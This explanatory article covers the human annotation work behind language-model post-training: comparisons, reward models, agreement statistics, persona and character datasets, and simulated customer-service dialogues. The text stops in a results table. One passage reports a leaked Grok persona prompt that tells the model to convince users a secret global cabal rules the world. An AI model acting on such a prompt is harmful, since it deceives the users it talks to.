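# Human annotation tasks for training language models beyond pairwise ranking

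## What are people asked to do when a language model is trained?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, a long first stage in which it learns to continue passages that come largely from the internet. After this stage it can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

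Developers turn a language model into a usable product in a later phase of training, called post-training, and they pay people to produce some of the material for it. These annotators, also called labelers, contractors or AI trainers, write, act out, judge and correct text that developers use to train or test a model. The best-known task is pairwise comparison, in which the annotator reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. The many other tasks require quite different abilities.

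### Where human work enters training

The simplest task is to write a demonstration, which is a response or dialogue for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations much as it did on internet text, by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Developers usually score only its predictions of the response, so that it learns to answer requests rather than write them.

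Developers use human judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a response is. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces a great many responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The reward model does the scoring because there are too many responses for any team of annotators to read.

Some reinforcement learning needs no judgement of quality, because a program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. For the many requests that can't be checked this way, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often weighted. People may contribute the criteria, and a model grader (a language model that scores responses in place of a person) applies them to each response. People also help build test sets by writing questions, settling the correct answers and judging what a finished model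 produces.

The balance between these contributions has shifted considerably. Lambert describes the standard recipe at the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly by human writers, followed by comparisons on about 100,000 prompts (the texts that users give the model). Tülu 3, an open model that the research institute Ai2 released in 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models. On Lambert's account, model-written demonstrations have now largely displaced human ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear how far models have replaced people in making comparisons. A human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent, yet leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. They publish little about it, and nobody outside them knows how much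 human and model data they use.

### Several tasks in one pipeline: InstructGPT

The training of InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI, is the best-documented early case of one small workforce doing several of these jobs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. To pass, candidates needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average score of about 6 on the written answers.

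The contractors began by writing prompts, because few customers at that time sent plain instructions to GPT-3, the model from which InstructGPT started. They made up some prompts freely, based others on uses that customers had named when applying for access, and wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples. Contractors also wrote the demonstrations. The training set for supervised fine-tuning held about 13,000 prompts, nearly nine in ten from contractors and the rest from customers. That number overstates the amount of writing, because the researchers made several training items from one instruction by sampling different sets of its worked examples. Most demonstrations were also short, and half of those written for the contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer.

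For the reward model, the contractors worked through about 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine responses. They looked at the responses one at a time, giving each an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it from a list of eleven. These included whether the response missed the instruction, made something up, contained violent content, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed.

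The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings. They used the scores and labels to compare the finished models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and the labels partly explain why. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only information from the text provided, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other labels, such as those for sexual and violent content, came up too rarely to show a difference between the models.

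Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The change was sensible because an annotator who has no way of knowing whether a response is potentially harmful can still tick the box, and the resulting data look the same as data from someone who does know.

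The contractors' instructions mattered as well as the questions. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that it was impossible to predict accurately.

### From comparisons to a reward

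Comparison is an attractive task because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. However, each comparison records only the two responses and which one the annotator preferred, and the reward model must learn from many such records to give every response a score.

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r, the formula becomes:

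P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. When A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so annotators should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training works backwards from the annotators' choices to the rewards. The reward model assigns a number to each response, the formula converts the gap into a probability, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the annotator made. When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Adjusting the reward model to lower the average penalty pushes the rewards of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down.

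Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings because one sitting produced many pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once. They then trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of the contractors' judgments.

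A pairwise comparison doesn't record whether either response is good. Suppose a customer asks how long a refund will take, and both responses invent a figure. An annotator who picks the politer one has done the job correctly, but the resulting label doesn't record that both figures were invented. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative. Training can't recover the missing information, because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same 73% probability that the first response is preferred as rewards of 101 and 100, so no point on the scale means "good" or even "acceptable". Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scale until the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

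The size of the gap measures how predictable the annotators' choice is, not how much better the winner is. If 95 out of 100 annotators prefer the version of a letter without a spelling mistake, the gap is about 3, even if the mistake is trivial.

The comparison also leaves out the annotator's reason. In the refund example, the annotator chose based on tone, but the reward model is trained only on the two texts and the choice, so it can learn to reward any feature that tends to appear in preferred responses. Lambert warns that biases in preference data, including those toward certain lengths and formatting habits, can pass into the finished model. Lastly, both responses omit when the customer's money will arrive, and comparing them more times will not produce a response that includes it.

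### Writing, scoring, setting criteria and repairing

Each of the other annotation tasks provides information that a comparison lacks, but requires more from the annotator. One can sort them by what the annotator does.

| What the annotator does | Examples | What the developer gains | What the annotator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes or acts | Writing a demonstration; speaking as a persona, which is a written description of a character; playing a customer or a support agent | Text for the model to imitate | Produce a good or realistic response, not just recognise one |
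| Scores | Giving an absolute rating, which is a score for one response by itself; judging how human a text sounds | A level of quality as well as an order | Hold the same standard from one response to the next |
| Sets criteria | Writing a rubric | Stated reasons that someone else, or a model grader, can apply | Foresee what separates good responses from bad ones |
| Marks or repairs | Highlighting a false claim; rewriting a clumsy sentence | The place of the fault and often its remedy | Notice the fault and know what is right |

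Real jobs mix these tasks. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* draws on interviews with four freelance journalists who took such work. Darius Osborne reviews AI-generated videos and other material for Meta. He looks for visual glitches, surreal errors and inappropriate content, and labels whether the material meets quality standards. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI working on its chatbot Grok. She corrected its transcriptions of speech in different accents, helped train it in Hindi and Urdu, and flagged unnatural phrasing. She also traced how the model had arrived at its answers and corrected made-up facts, especially about politics, crime and breaking news.

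Bisma Farooq, in India, worked by the task for Invisible Technologies, anonymising images, identifying whether text was in Urdu or English, and flagging incorrect language. In Germany, Bettina Blass spent a year and a half with the startup tisix.io, writing the rules for an editing tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She had to spell out even what any journalist knows, such as that news reports put the most important facts first.

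The four journalists' work includes scoring, repair and setting criteria, and none of the four mentions picking the better of two answers. The tasks range in difficulty from spotting a sixth finger in a video, which takes a moment, to deciding whether a claim about this morning's news is true, which may take reporting. Four journalists are not a representative sample of the world's annotators, and Blass's rules may have steered a finished model without training a new one.

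### How to tell whether a judgement can be trusted

Reliability and validity matter in all of these tasks. Judgements are reliable if they come out the same when a second annotator, or the same annotator at a later time, repeats them. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, if every annotator mistook long answers for accurate ones, they would agree closely with each other, but their judgements of accuracy would be wrong.

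The usual evidence for reliability is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same judgement. A plain percentage can flatter, because two people who paid no attention would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two annotators sort the same items into categories. It takes the agreement observed (p_o), subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce (p_e), and divides by the most that the annotators could have gained over chance:

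kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators each accept 80 of 100 responses and reject the rest, and they give the same verdict on 74. Two people who accepted 80% of responses at random would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is so low because the annotators both accept 67 responses but both reject only 7, out of the 20 that each rejects. This is a problem for a developer who wants to weed out bad responses, because the rejections are the verdicts that matter most for that purpose.

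Kappa depends on how evenly the labels are spread across categories. If each annotator had accepted 50 responses instead of 80, the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48. Both kappa and percentage agreement are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurred.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of annotators, to data in which some annotators skipped items, and to ordered scores, where the difference between 4 and 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than the difference between 1 and 5. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

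Ouyang and colleagues reported that their InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time and called this quite high, but that figure is not corrected for chance. If we ignore ties and assume either response was equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. A separate group of contractors agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test. To save money, most of the training comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so the training data don't show where another person would have chosen differently.

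In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to compare 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Two annotators judged each pair and could prefer either response or neither. They agreed on 59% of pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 in a version that counts opposite preferences as a larger disagreement than a preference against a "neither". The instructions were deliberately vague about what quality meant, which probably lowered agreement. Even so, the kappa is close to the rough estimate for OpenAI's screened and closely supervised contractors.

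Validity is harder to check because it requires some idea of the right answer from outside the annotation. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, judged responses to other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor could misunderstand what the user wanted. If two contractors misread a prompt in the same way, their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

Dsouza and Kovatchev partially checked what these tasks measure by having the same annotators compare pairs of responses and also rate each response separately from 1 to 5, at different times and in a different order. If both tasks measured quality, a person's ratings should have predicted that person's preferences. They did for only 60% of pairs, barely more often than two different people agreed on the comparison task, although the kappa was somewhat higher than between people, at 0.50. Outright reversals were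 uncommon, at about 12%, and in the other mismatches the annotator saw a difference in one task but not the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Some of the gap may be ordinary inconsistency, since people also contradict themselves when they repeat an identical task. Either way, developers who change the form of the question should expect somewhat different answers from the same people about the same text.

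## What does a model learn from people who write and act out personas?

In persona work, annotators write new text instead of comparing or rating existing responses. One person describes a character, and someone then speaks as that character in a conversation. Researchers tried this in the late 2010s because the chatbots of the time had no consistent identity. Many were trained on Twitter threads or film subtitles, which mix the words of many different speakers, so their replies were a blend of all of them. Such a chatbot could mention its dog in one message and deny having pets in the next.

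In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the model a short profile to speak from. They needed conversations in which people did the same, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to produce them, and called the dataset PERSONA-CHAT.

### Writing a character in five sentences

The workers first wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five sentences of no more than 15 words. They saw a single example, about a vegetarian swimmer whose father used to work for Ford. They were instructed not to use personal information, so the personas were meant to be fictional.

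A second group of workers then rewrote every character. Each new sentence had to describe something else that could be true of the same person, and the software issued a warning if a worker reused a meaningful word from the original. One character and its rewrite look like this:

| Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| I play a lot of fantasy videogames. | RPGs are my favorite genre. |
| I have a computer science degree. | I also went to school to work with technology. |
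| My mother is a medical doctor. | The woman who gave birth to me is a physician. |
| I am very shy. | I am not a social person. |
| I like to build model spaceships. | I enjoy working with my hands. |

Few people would describe their mother the way the third rewrite does, but the rewrites were meant to change the wording. People who play a character tend to repeat phrases from its description, even when asked not to. A program can then link the conversation to the profile by matching words, without representing what either means.

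Rewriting the profiles removed most or all of their benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested models by having them pick the real next message in a conversation from 20 candidates. A simple word-matching program picked correctly 21% of the time without a profile, 41% with the original profile and 21% with the rewritten one. A more capable model, which learned which profile sentences were relevant to the conversation, scored 32% without a profile, 51% with the original and 35% with the rewrite.

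Performance dropped when the profiles were rewritten, so most of the apparent benefit of having a persona came from shared vocabulary. Some of the drop is reasonable, because a rewrite can lose information. Nobody could work out from "I enjoy working with my hands" that the speaker builds spaceships. But the more capable model did better on both the original and the rewritten profiles when it had trained on the rewritten ones.

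### Chatting in character

To collect the conversations, the researchers paired workers at random and gave each of them one of the original characters. Neither could see the other's profile. The deliberately brief instructions were to chat naturally and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 messages, or about 15 per dialogue.

In an early trial, workers talked about their own characters too much. The researchers added an instruction to both ask and answer questions, which seemed to help, and paid a bonus for good dialogues. They also told workers not to copy their profiles into the chat, and wrote code that rejected messages containing copied text.

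A sample dialogue shows that the rules only partly worked. One worker plays an artist with four children who loves *Game of Thrones*, and mentions all of this in six short messages. The other plays a man who has been to Mexico four times this year, hates Mexican food, likes Cheetos and has a wife who no longer likes him, but he mentions only the Cheetos. The two do ask each other questions, but the artist shares details about her life faster than most strangers would.

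The added instruction didn't fully stop speakers from focusing on themselves either. Showing a model the partner's profile had much less effect on its predictions than showing it the speaker's own. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the speakers' self-focus and noted that different instructions would probably have changed the result. A model trained on these dialogues therefore learns patterns that come from the instructions as well as from the people who followed them.

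### What the raters could tell

To find out whether the personas had worked, the researchers repeated the setup but replaced one worker with a model, without telling the other worker. Some models selected replies from the training data, while others generated them word by word. After each chat, the worker scored the partner from 1 to 5 on fluency, engagingness and consistency of persona. The worker then chose which of two profiles, the real one and another picked at random, was more likely to be the partner's. The researchers collected 100 dialogues for each model and ran the same test with human partners.

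| Partner | Engagingness | Consistency | Correct profile chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
| Selecting model, no profile | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Selecting model, with profile | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Writing model, no profile | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
| Writing model, with profile | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Writing model trained on Twitter | 1.75 | 1.95 | 57% |

Workers could clearly detect the profiles, since guessing would give 50% in the last column. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that models with a profile came across as more consistent, but their results give this little support. The selecting model's consistency score rose by only 0.08 points with a profile, and the scores varied so widely that chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.19 between two sets of 100 dialogues. The same model's fall of 0.38 in engagingness is less likely to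 be due to chance. One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues suggested after analysing the dialogues, is that the model with a profile talked about itself more and responded less to the other person's interests.

The training data made a much bigger difference than the profile. Every model trained on PERSONA-CHAT was far more engaging than the one trained on Twitter, whether or not it was given a profile. So the models mainly learned from the workers how two strangers open a conversation. The test suited these models because the raters did the same task as the workers who wrote the training data.

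The profile question is also easier than it looks, because the wrong profile was chosen at random and a single mention of a cat or a brother could identify the right one. A simple word-matching program identified the human speakers' profiles from their messages with 94.3% accuracy, almost the same as the human judges. A model that recited its profile line by line would pass this test perfectly without being a convincing character. Zhang and colleagues' raters could therefore tell whether a model had mentioned the right facts, which is weaker evidence than a judgment of whether it had stayed in character.

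### One actor, one character

PERSONA-CHAT workers needed to keep a character going for only a few minutes. In *When Crowd Meets Persona*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2023) argued that a handful of facts adopted for one chat doesn't capture the lasting social traits that make people feel they know someone. For their Korean dataset, they recruited 11 "actors" from 20 applicants. A moderator from the crowdsourcing platform interviewed the candidates, and the researchers looked for a consistent and likeable character, the ability to lead a conversation, and empathy.

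Each actor invented a single character, not necessarily human, and kept it throughout the project. "Hungry Sloth", for example, is a night owl who has read fantasy novels for over 30 years, drinks hot coffee in midsummer and gets depressed when hungry. Ordinary crowd workers browsed the profiles, chose a character and wrote the first message. The actor then had to keep the conversation going.

The researchers told actors to tell many of their own stories, whereas Zhang and colleagues had tried to limit how much their workers did this. The dialogues were also longer, with at least 15 exchanges each. Every dialogue included at least three invented gaps, in which the actor announced that hours or days had passed. The gaps let actors simulate a longer acquaintance in one sitting and pause a conversation that was going badly.

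Each actor's target was about 300 dialogues over roughly a month and a half, or 4,500 replies in character even if every dialogue was the minimum length. The project had first planned on 600 dialogues per actor for a fixed payment. Actors found that target stressful, and the project switched to paying them per dialogue.

Both sides filled in a survey after each conversation, and Cho and colleagues analysed 1,658 of these records. The surveys covered seven qualities, including how much fun the conversation was, how naturally it flowed and how likeable the partner was. The actor's and the worker's answers were not significantly correlated on any of the seven. For fun, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But workers who found the conversation fun also tended to find the actor likeable, with a correlation of 0.71.

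Dialogues with more invented gaps tended to feel less natural to the actor and more natural to the worker, though both relationships were weak. Actors used gaps to escape from dull exchanges, so they had reason to associate them with awkwardness that the worker may never have noticed. A developer who kept only the "natural" dialogues for training would get a different dataset depending on whom they asked.

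None of the seven questions asked whether the actor had stayed in character. The best evidence comes from interviews with four of the actors, and it is mixed. Two found it hard to answer the same questions about their profiles repeatedly. One prepared a list of standard answers, and another studied subjects the character was supposed to know. The actor with the prepared answers played someone kind and gentle but admitted to becoming slightly aggressive with workers who behaved inappropriately. Over time, this actor also adapted more to each partner than to the original character.

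The moderator, who compared the job to psychiatric consultation, also noticed this strain in the actors, who struggled most when a worker annoyed them and their character wouldn't have shown it. The moderator found it harder to support actors whose characters were very unlike them, such as a quiet person playing a lively one, and suggested that actors build characters around their own way of opening up to people.

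The two projects suggest that people can reliably keep to a few facts about a character for the length of a chat, but find it much harder to keep up a temperament for weeks with strangers who may be rude. A model trained on such dialogues will learn some mixture of the character's traits and those of the person playing it.

### Does an invented character resemble a real person?

That mixture may be fine if the aim is a lifelike character, since the actor is at least a real person. But neither project compared its characters with real people, so the resemblance is an assumption, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

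Cho and colleagues warn that people paid to chat may behave differently from people who chat because they want to. When they sorted the vocabulary of the Korean dialogues into eight topics, most were predictable, such as food, music and travel. One topic, however, combined work and education with the crowdsourcing project itself, which participants sometimes discussed even though they were supposed to be playing a character and a stranger getting acquainted.

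Characters also have jobs that the people playing them may never have done. One PERSONA-CHAT character is a doctor who loves meat and has one brother, and the worker assigned this profile needed no medical training. Cho and colleagues advised actors who played professors or film directors to rely on background information and common sense. The model therefore learns a layperson's idea of how a doctor or professor talks. This is harmless in small talk, but less so if a user treats the character as a real doctor or professor.

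A profile can also push a model towards caricature. Cho and colleagues gave HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, the opening of a real dialogue in which Hungry Sloth has just finished three days of urgent work. In the original dialogue, the human actor then asked for something to cheer them up, and later for permission to sleep. Without the profile, the model had the sloth say it would rest. With the profile, it had the other speaker offer to buy dinner and the sloth reply that it was "soooo hungry". The researchers took this as a sign that the profile had come through. I agree, but the model also picked up the most obvious word in the profile, while the actor had played someone who was tired. This is only one example, from a model that is now old.

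### From profiles to system prompts

The closest modern counterpart to the PERSONA-CHAT profile is the system prompt, text that the developer places before a conversation and that users don't normally see. Today's models can play a character from such a description without special training on persona dialogues. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes several system prompts that became visible on the website of xAI's chatbot Grok, including those for a doctor, a therapist, a conspiracy theorist and a romantic anime character called Ani.

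The five-sentence PERSONA-CHAT profiles listed facts about a speaker, whereas these prompts also set how the character speaks and what it should try to achieve with the user. One specifies an "ELEVATED and WILD voice", and the conspiracy theorist's prompt tells the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Checking whether a model has mentioned the right facts would miss most of this.

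Companies publish little about the persona work they commission, and leaks reveal only some of the rest. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. The documents contained internal instructions and training data from projects for major clients, including Meta, Google and xAI.

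### Ten sentences in place of ten thousand dialogues

A system prompt doesn't change the model, so the character disappears when the prompt is removed. Developers who want a lasting character use character training, which builds the traits into the model. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic uses it to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic's method draws on Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to help produce its own training data, but the company hasn't disclosed all the details. Maiya and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, therefore built and released an open version.

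People do much less of the writing in this method. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious assistant. One of the humorous assistant's statements, for example, is that it isn't afraid to tease gently. The researchers also wrote a few user requests to bring out each trait, then used a language model to generate more.

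Models then produced the training data in two steps. In the first, a large "teacher" model received the list of traits and answered the requests in character, while the smaller model in training answered the same requests without the list. The training treated the teacher's answer as the preferred one in every pair, so the data had the form of pairwise comparisons even though no one had compared the answers.

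In the second step, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself, such as letters or biographies, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides, and was then trained on all of them. The researchers wanted it to fill in details of the character that their list had left out. For example, one model with a relaxed personality wrote that "Llama" stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model generated these 12,000 texts, slightly more than the number of dialogues in PERSONA-CHAT, from a page of human writing.

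Models trained on their own output can lose variety. Maiya and colleagues found that the self-descriptions were much more alike than the conversations, and that adding the conversations reduced the problem. Their results show that a model can supply the dialogue once a person has decided what the character is like. People wrote all 11 lists, so we can't tell from these results whether a model could have written equally good ones.

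The training mostly changed the style of the models' responses. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of one model all declined to help, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues also report that these characters were more resistant to attempts to break the role-play than characters set by a system prompt, and less exaggerated than those in similar studies.

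To measure the change, the researchers gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. A model grader then judged from the response which trait the model had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 of these judgements to calculate how strongly the model favoured each of about 150 traits. This method avoids relying on the model's description of its own personality, which earlier studies had found to correlate only weakly with how people perceive the model. The measure distinguished an assistant devoted to human flourishing, which leaned more towards ethics, from a similar but loving one, which was gentler.

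The scores also helped the researchers revise their wording. The person who writes the list has to predict how a sentence like "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections" will affect a model, and the scores show which traits the sentence encouraged by accident.

However, the measure is weakened by its use of GLM 4.5 Air as the grader, because the same model had served as the teacher. If its standard for "supportive" differs from most people's, the smaller models would have learned that standard and then been graded by it. The shared teacher may also explain part of the rise in the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings, from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards. Maiya and colleagues read this as different models converging on the same character, but all three had learned that character from the same teacher's performance of it.

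## How close do simulated customer-service conversations come to real ones?

A customer who contacts a company wants something, such as a refund or a new password, whereas the speakers in PERSONA-CHAT only had to get acquainted. The support agent has to work out what the customer wants, look up records and apply the company's rules. Developers who want a model to do the agent's job need examples of such conversations, but companies rarely release theirs, so researchers have mostly paid people to act out conversations instead. Takanobu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) wrote their own service manuals for *Manual-Guided Dialogue for Flexible Conversational Agents* because commercial restrictions and privacy made real manuals and the matching dialogues largely unavailable.

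### The hidden operator

In the standard method, called Wizard of Oz, one person talks to what seems to be a computer program while a hidden person, the wizard, supplies the replies. Developers use it because they need conversations to build a system but can't record conversations with a system that doesn't exist yet. If they instead record people using a weak early version, the users simplify their language to suit it, and the next version learns from that simplified language.

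*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method for online crowd workers and collected 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. Software generated an errand for each tourist, such as booking a four-star hotel with free wifi in the centre of Cambridge for three people, then a table at a moderately priced Australasian restaurant nearby. The tourist saw the errand one piece at a time. The clerk entered the tourist's requirements in a form that searched a database and recorded what the clerk had understood at each point.

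The 1,249 workers could share a conversation, each reading the earlier messages before adding one. Budzianowski and colleagues found few incoherent dialogues. However, a worker who writes only one message has no chance to become impatient over ten. Some errands also included a planned disappointment. For example, the tourist was told to ask for a British restaurant if there was no Australasian one, and so lost nothing when the clerk said no. For *RiSAWOZ*, a later Chinese dataset, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the same pair of trained workers together for the whole conversation.

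### Two cheaper methods

A developer can save money by having one worker write both sides of a conversation. *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) used both this method and the Wizard of Oz method for six errands, such as ordering pizza and booking cinema tickets. In the 5,507 Wizard of Oz conversations, workers spoke into their laptops to what they had been told was a digital assistant. A trained operator typed the replies, and a computer voice read them out. For another 7,708 conversations, a single worker imagined the exchange and wrote it down. This cost about a sixth as much per dialogue because it needed no operators or transcription.

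A person who writes both sides of a conversation knows what each speaker means, so Byrne and colleagues never saw the misunderstandings that sometimes frustrated people in the two-person version. One worker was told to write a booking that fails. In that conversation, the customer finds three showings of two films sold out, calls this "too bad", declines an offer to check another cinema and thanks the assistant.

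Yet the self-written conversations look richer on a common measure, perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Byrne and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 conversations of each kind and measured a perplexity of about 16 for the self-written ones and 6 for the two-person ones. They took this as a sign of greater diversity. The trained operators may also have repeated themselves, since they spent an hour at a time on one kind of errand. The more artificial method scored higher, so high perplexity doesn't prove that a conversation is realistic.

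In the other cheap method, people supply only the wording. For *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018), Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues first had two programs converse. The customer program received a goal and a profile, which set how many requirements it gave at once and how likely it was to change them. The programs exchanged codes such as "inform(date=tomorrow, time=evening)", and software turned these into simple template sentences. Workers then rewrote the whole conversation in natural English, and two more workers checked that each new line kept the original meaning.

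Shah and colleagues argued that workers left to chat freely may not behave like real users either, for example when they give every requirement in one message. Their method avoids this by simulating the customers, but those customers can do only what the programmers foresaw. They accepted this limitation because they wanted a first version that handled expected cases reliably and that developers could then improve with real users.

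### Support agents with a rulebook

In all these datasets, the agent's job is to find or book what the customer asks for, but real support agents often have to refuse. For the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (2021), Chen, Chen and colleagues wrote guidelines for an imaginary online shop and collected 10,042 conversations in which agents had to follow them. The guidelines covered 55 kinds of problem, each with its own sequence of steps. For instance, an agent had to check a purchase before offering a refund and verify the customer's identity before resetting a password. In some cases the agent pressed an "Ask the Oracle" button to find out whether the complaint was valid, so agents couldn't memorise how each problem ended.

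Workers who wanted to play agents needed 80% to pass a 20-question quiz, and only about 20% of them passed. Chen and colleagues then gave them the answer key, ten-minute training videos and a group chat for live advice. They also rewarded agents for correctly identifying what the customer wanted, which encouraged them to ask questions instead of guessing.

The agents had to ask questions because customers received only a vague prompt, such as wanting to keep a subscription for another year. The prompt didn't name the procedure or include the details the agent would need. A question about an order could fall under more than a dozen procedures. Both sides knew they were talking to a person, because Chen and colleagues wanted natural replies rather than the clipped commands people give to machines.

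This design makes the agent's side of the conversation more demanding and probably more lifelike. The customer is still a worker playing an assigned role, with no real subscription to lose if the guidelines rule out an extension.

### NatCS and five real call centres

In *NATCS*, Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023) went further by imitating spoken calls between customers and human agents and comparing the results with real calls. They work at Amazon and had access to transcripts from five commercial call centres in retail and finance.

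Participants received a profile of a mock company, with its products and prices, and a list of things customers might ask for. Each conversation also had to include certain features, assigned according to quotas. At least 60% of conversations had to contain chit-chat, 30% a pause while someone looked something up, 20% a corrected detail, 10% a change of request and 5% frustration. In the spoken version, two people acted out the scenario, and the recording was transcribed. In the self-written version, one person wrote both parts as if they had been spoken, with further quotas for features such as hesitations, rambling and "uh huh".

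Gung and colleagues based the quotas on ten transcripts from one call centre. Reading these could show them some of what happens in calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often anything happens. A 5% quota for frustration amounts to half a call in ten. If one of the ten callers was frustrated, the true share of frustrated callers at that centre could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%.

Even so, the conversations were much closer to real ones than the older datasets were.

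| Measure | Older datasets | NatCS | Real calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 14–22 | 60–72 | 53–100 |
| Perplexity | 4.9–10.4 | 11.6–11.7 | 15.5 |
| Distinct sequences of three details | 11–12% | 31–35% | 58% |
| Turns that move the task forward | 53–71% | 43–45% | 28% |
| Realism, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.9–3.4 | 4.1–4.3 | 4.7 |

The third row measures how much customers vary the order in which they give details such as an account number or a date. A low figure means the same sequences recur often, as happens when conversations follow a template. The figure also tends to fall as a dataset grows, so differences in size may explain some of the gap. Neither of the two older datasets in this row and the last row is MultiWOZ.

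Six dialogue researchers who rated short extracts for realism found real customers wordier than those in NatCS. Consistent with this, nearly three-quarters of the turns in real calls did not move the task forward by stating a request or asking for, giving or confirming a detail. NatCS customers gave about 12 to 14 details per conversation, compared with 7 in real calls. Participants who had a sheet of things to cover dealt with more business than real callers did, in conversations of similar length.

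Gung and colleagues also tested whether the acted calls could replace real ones as training data. They trained classifiers to label the turns that do this basic work, then tried them on real calls. One training set was SGD, an older dataset that workers wrote by paraphrasing computer-generated outlines. Precision is the share of a classifier's labels that were correct, recall is the share of the correct labels it found, and F1 combines the two.

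| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 41% | 26% | 32% |
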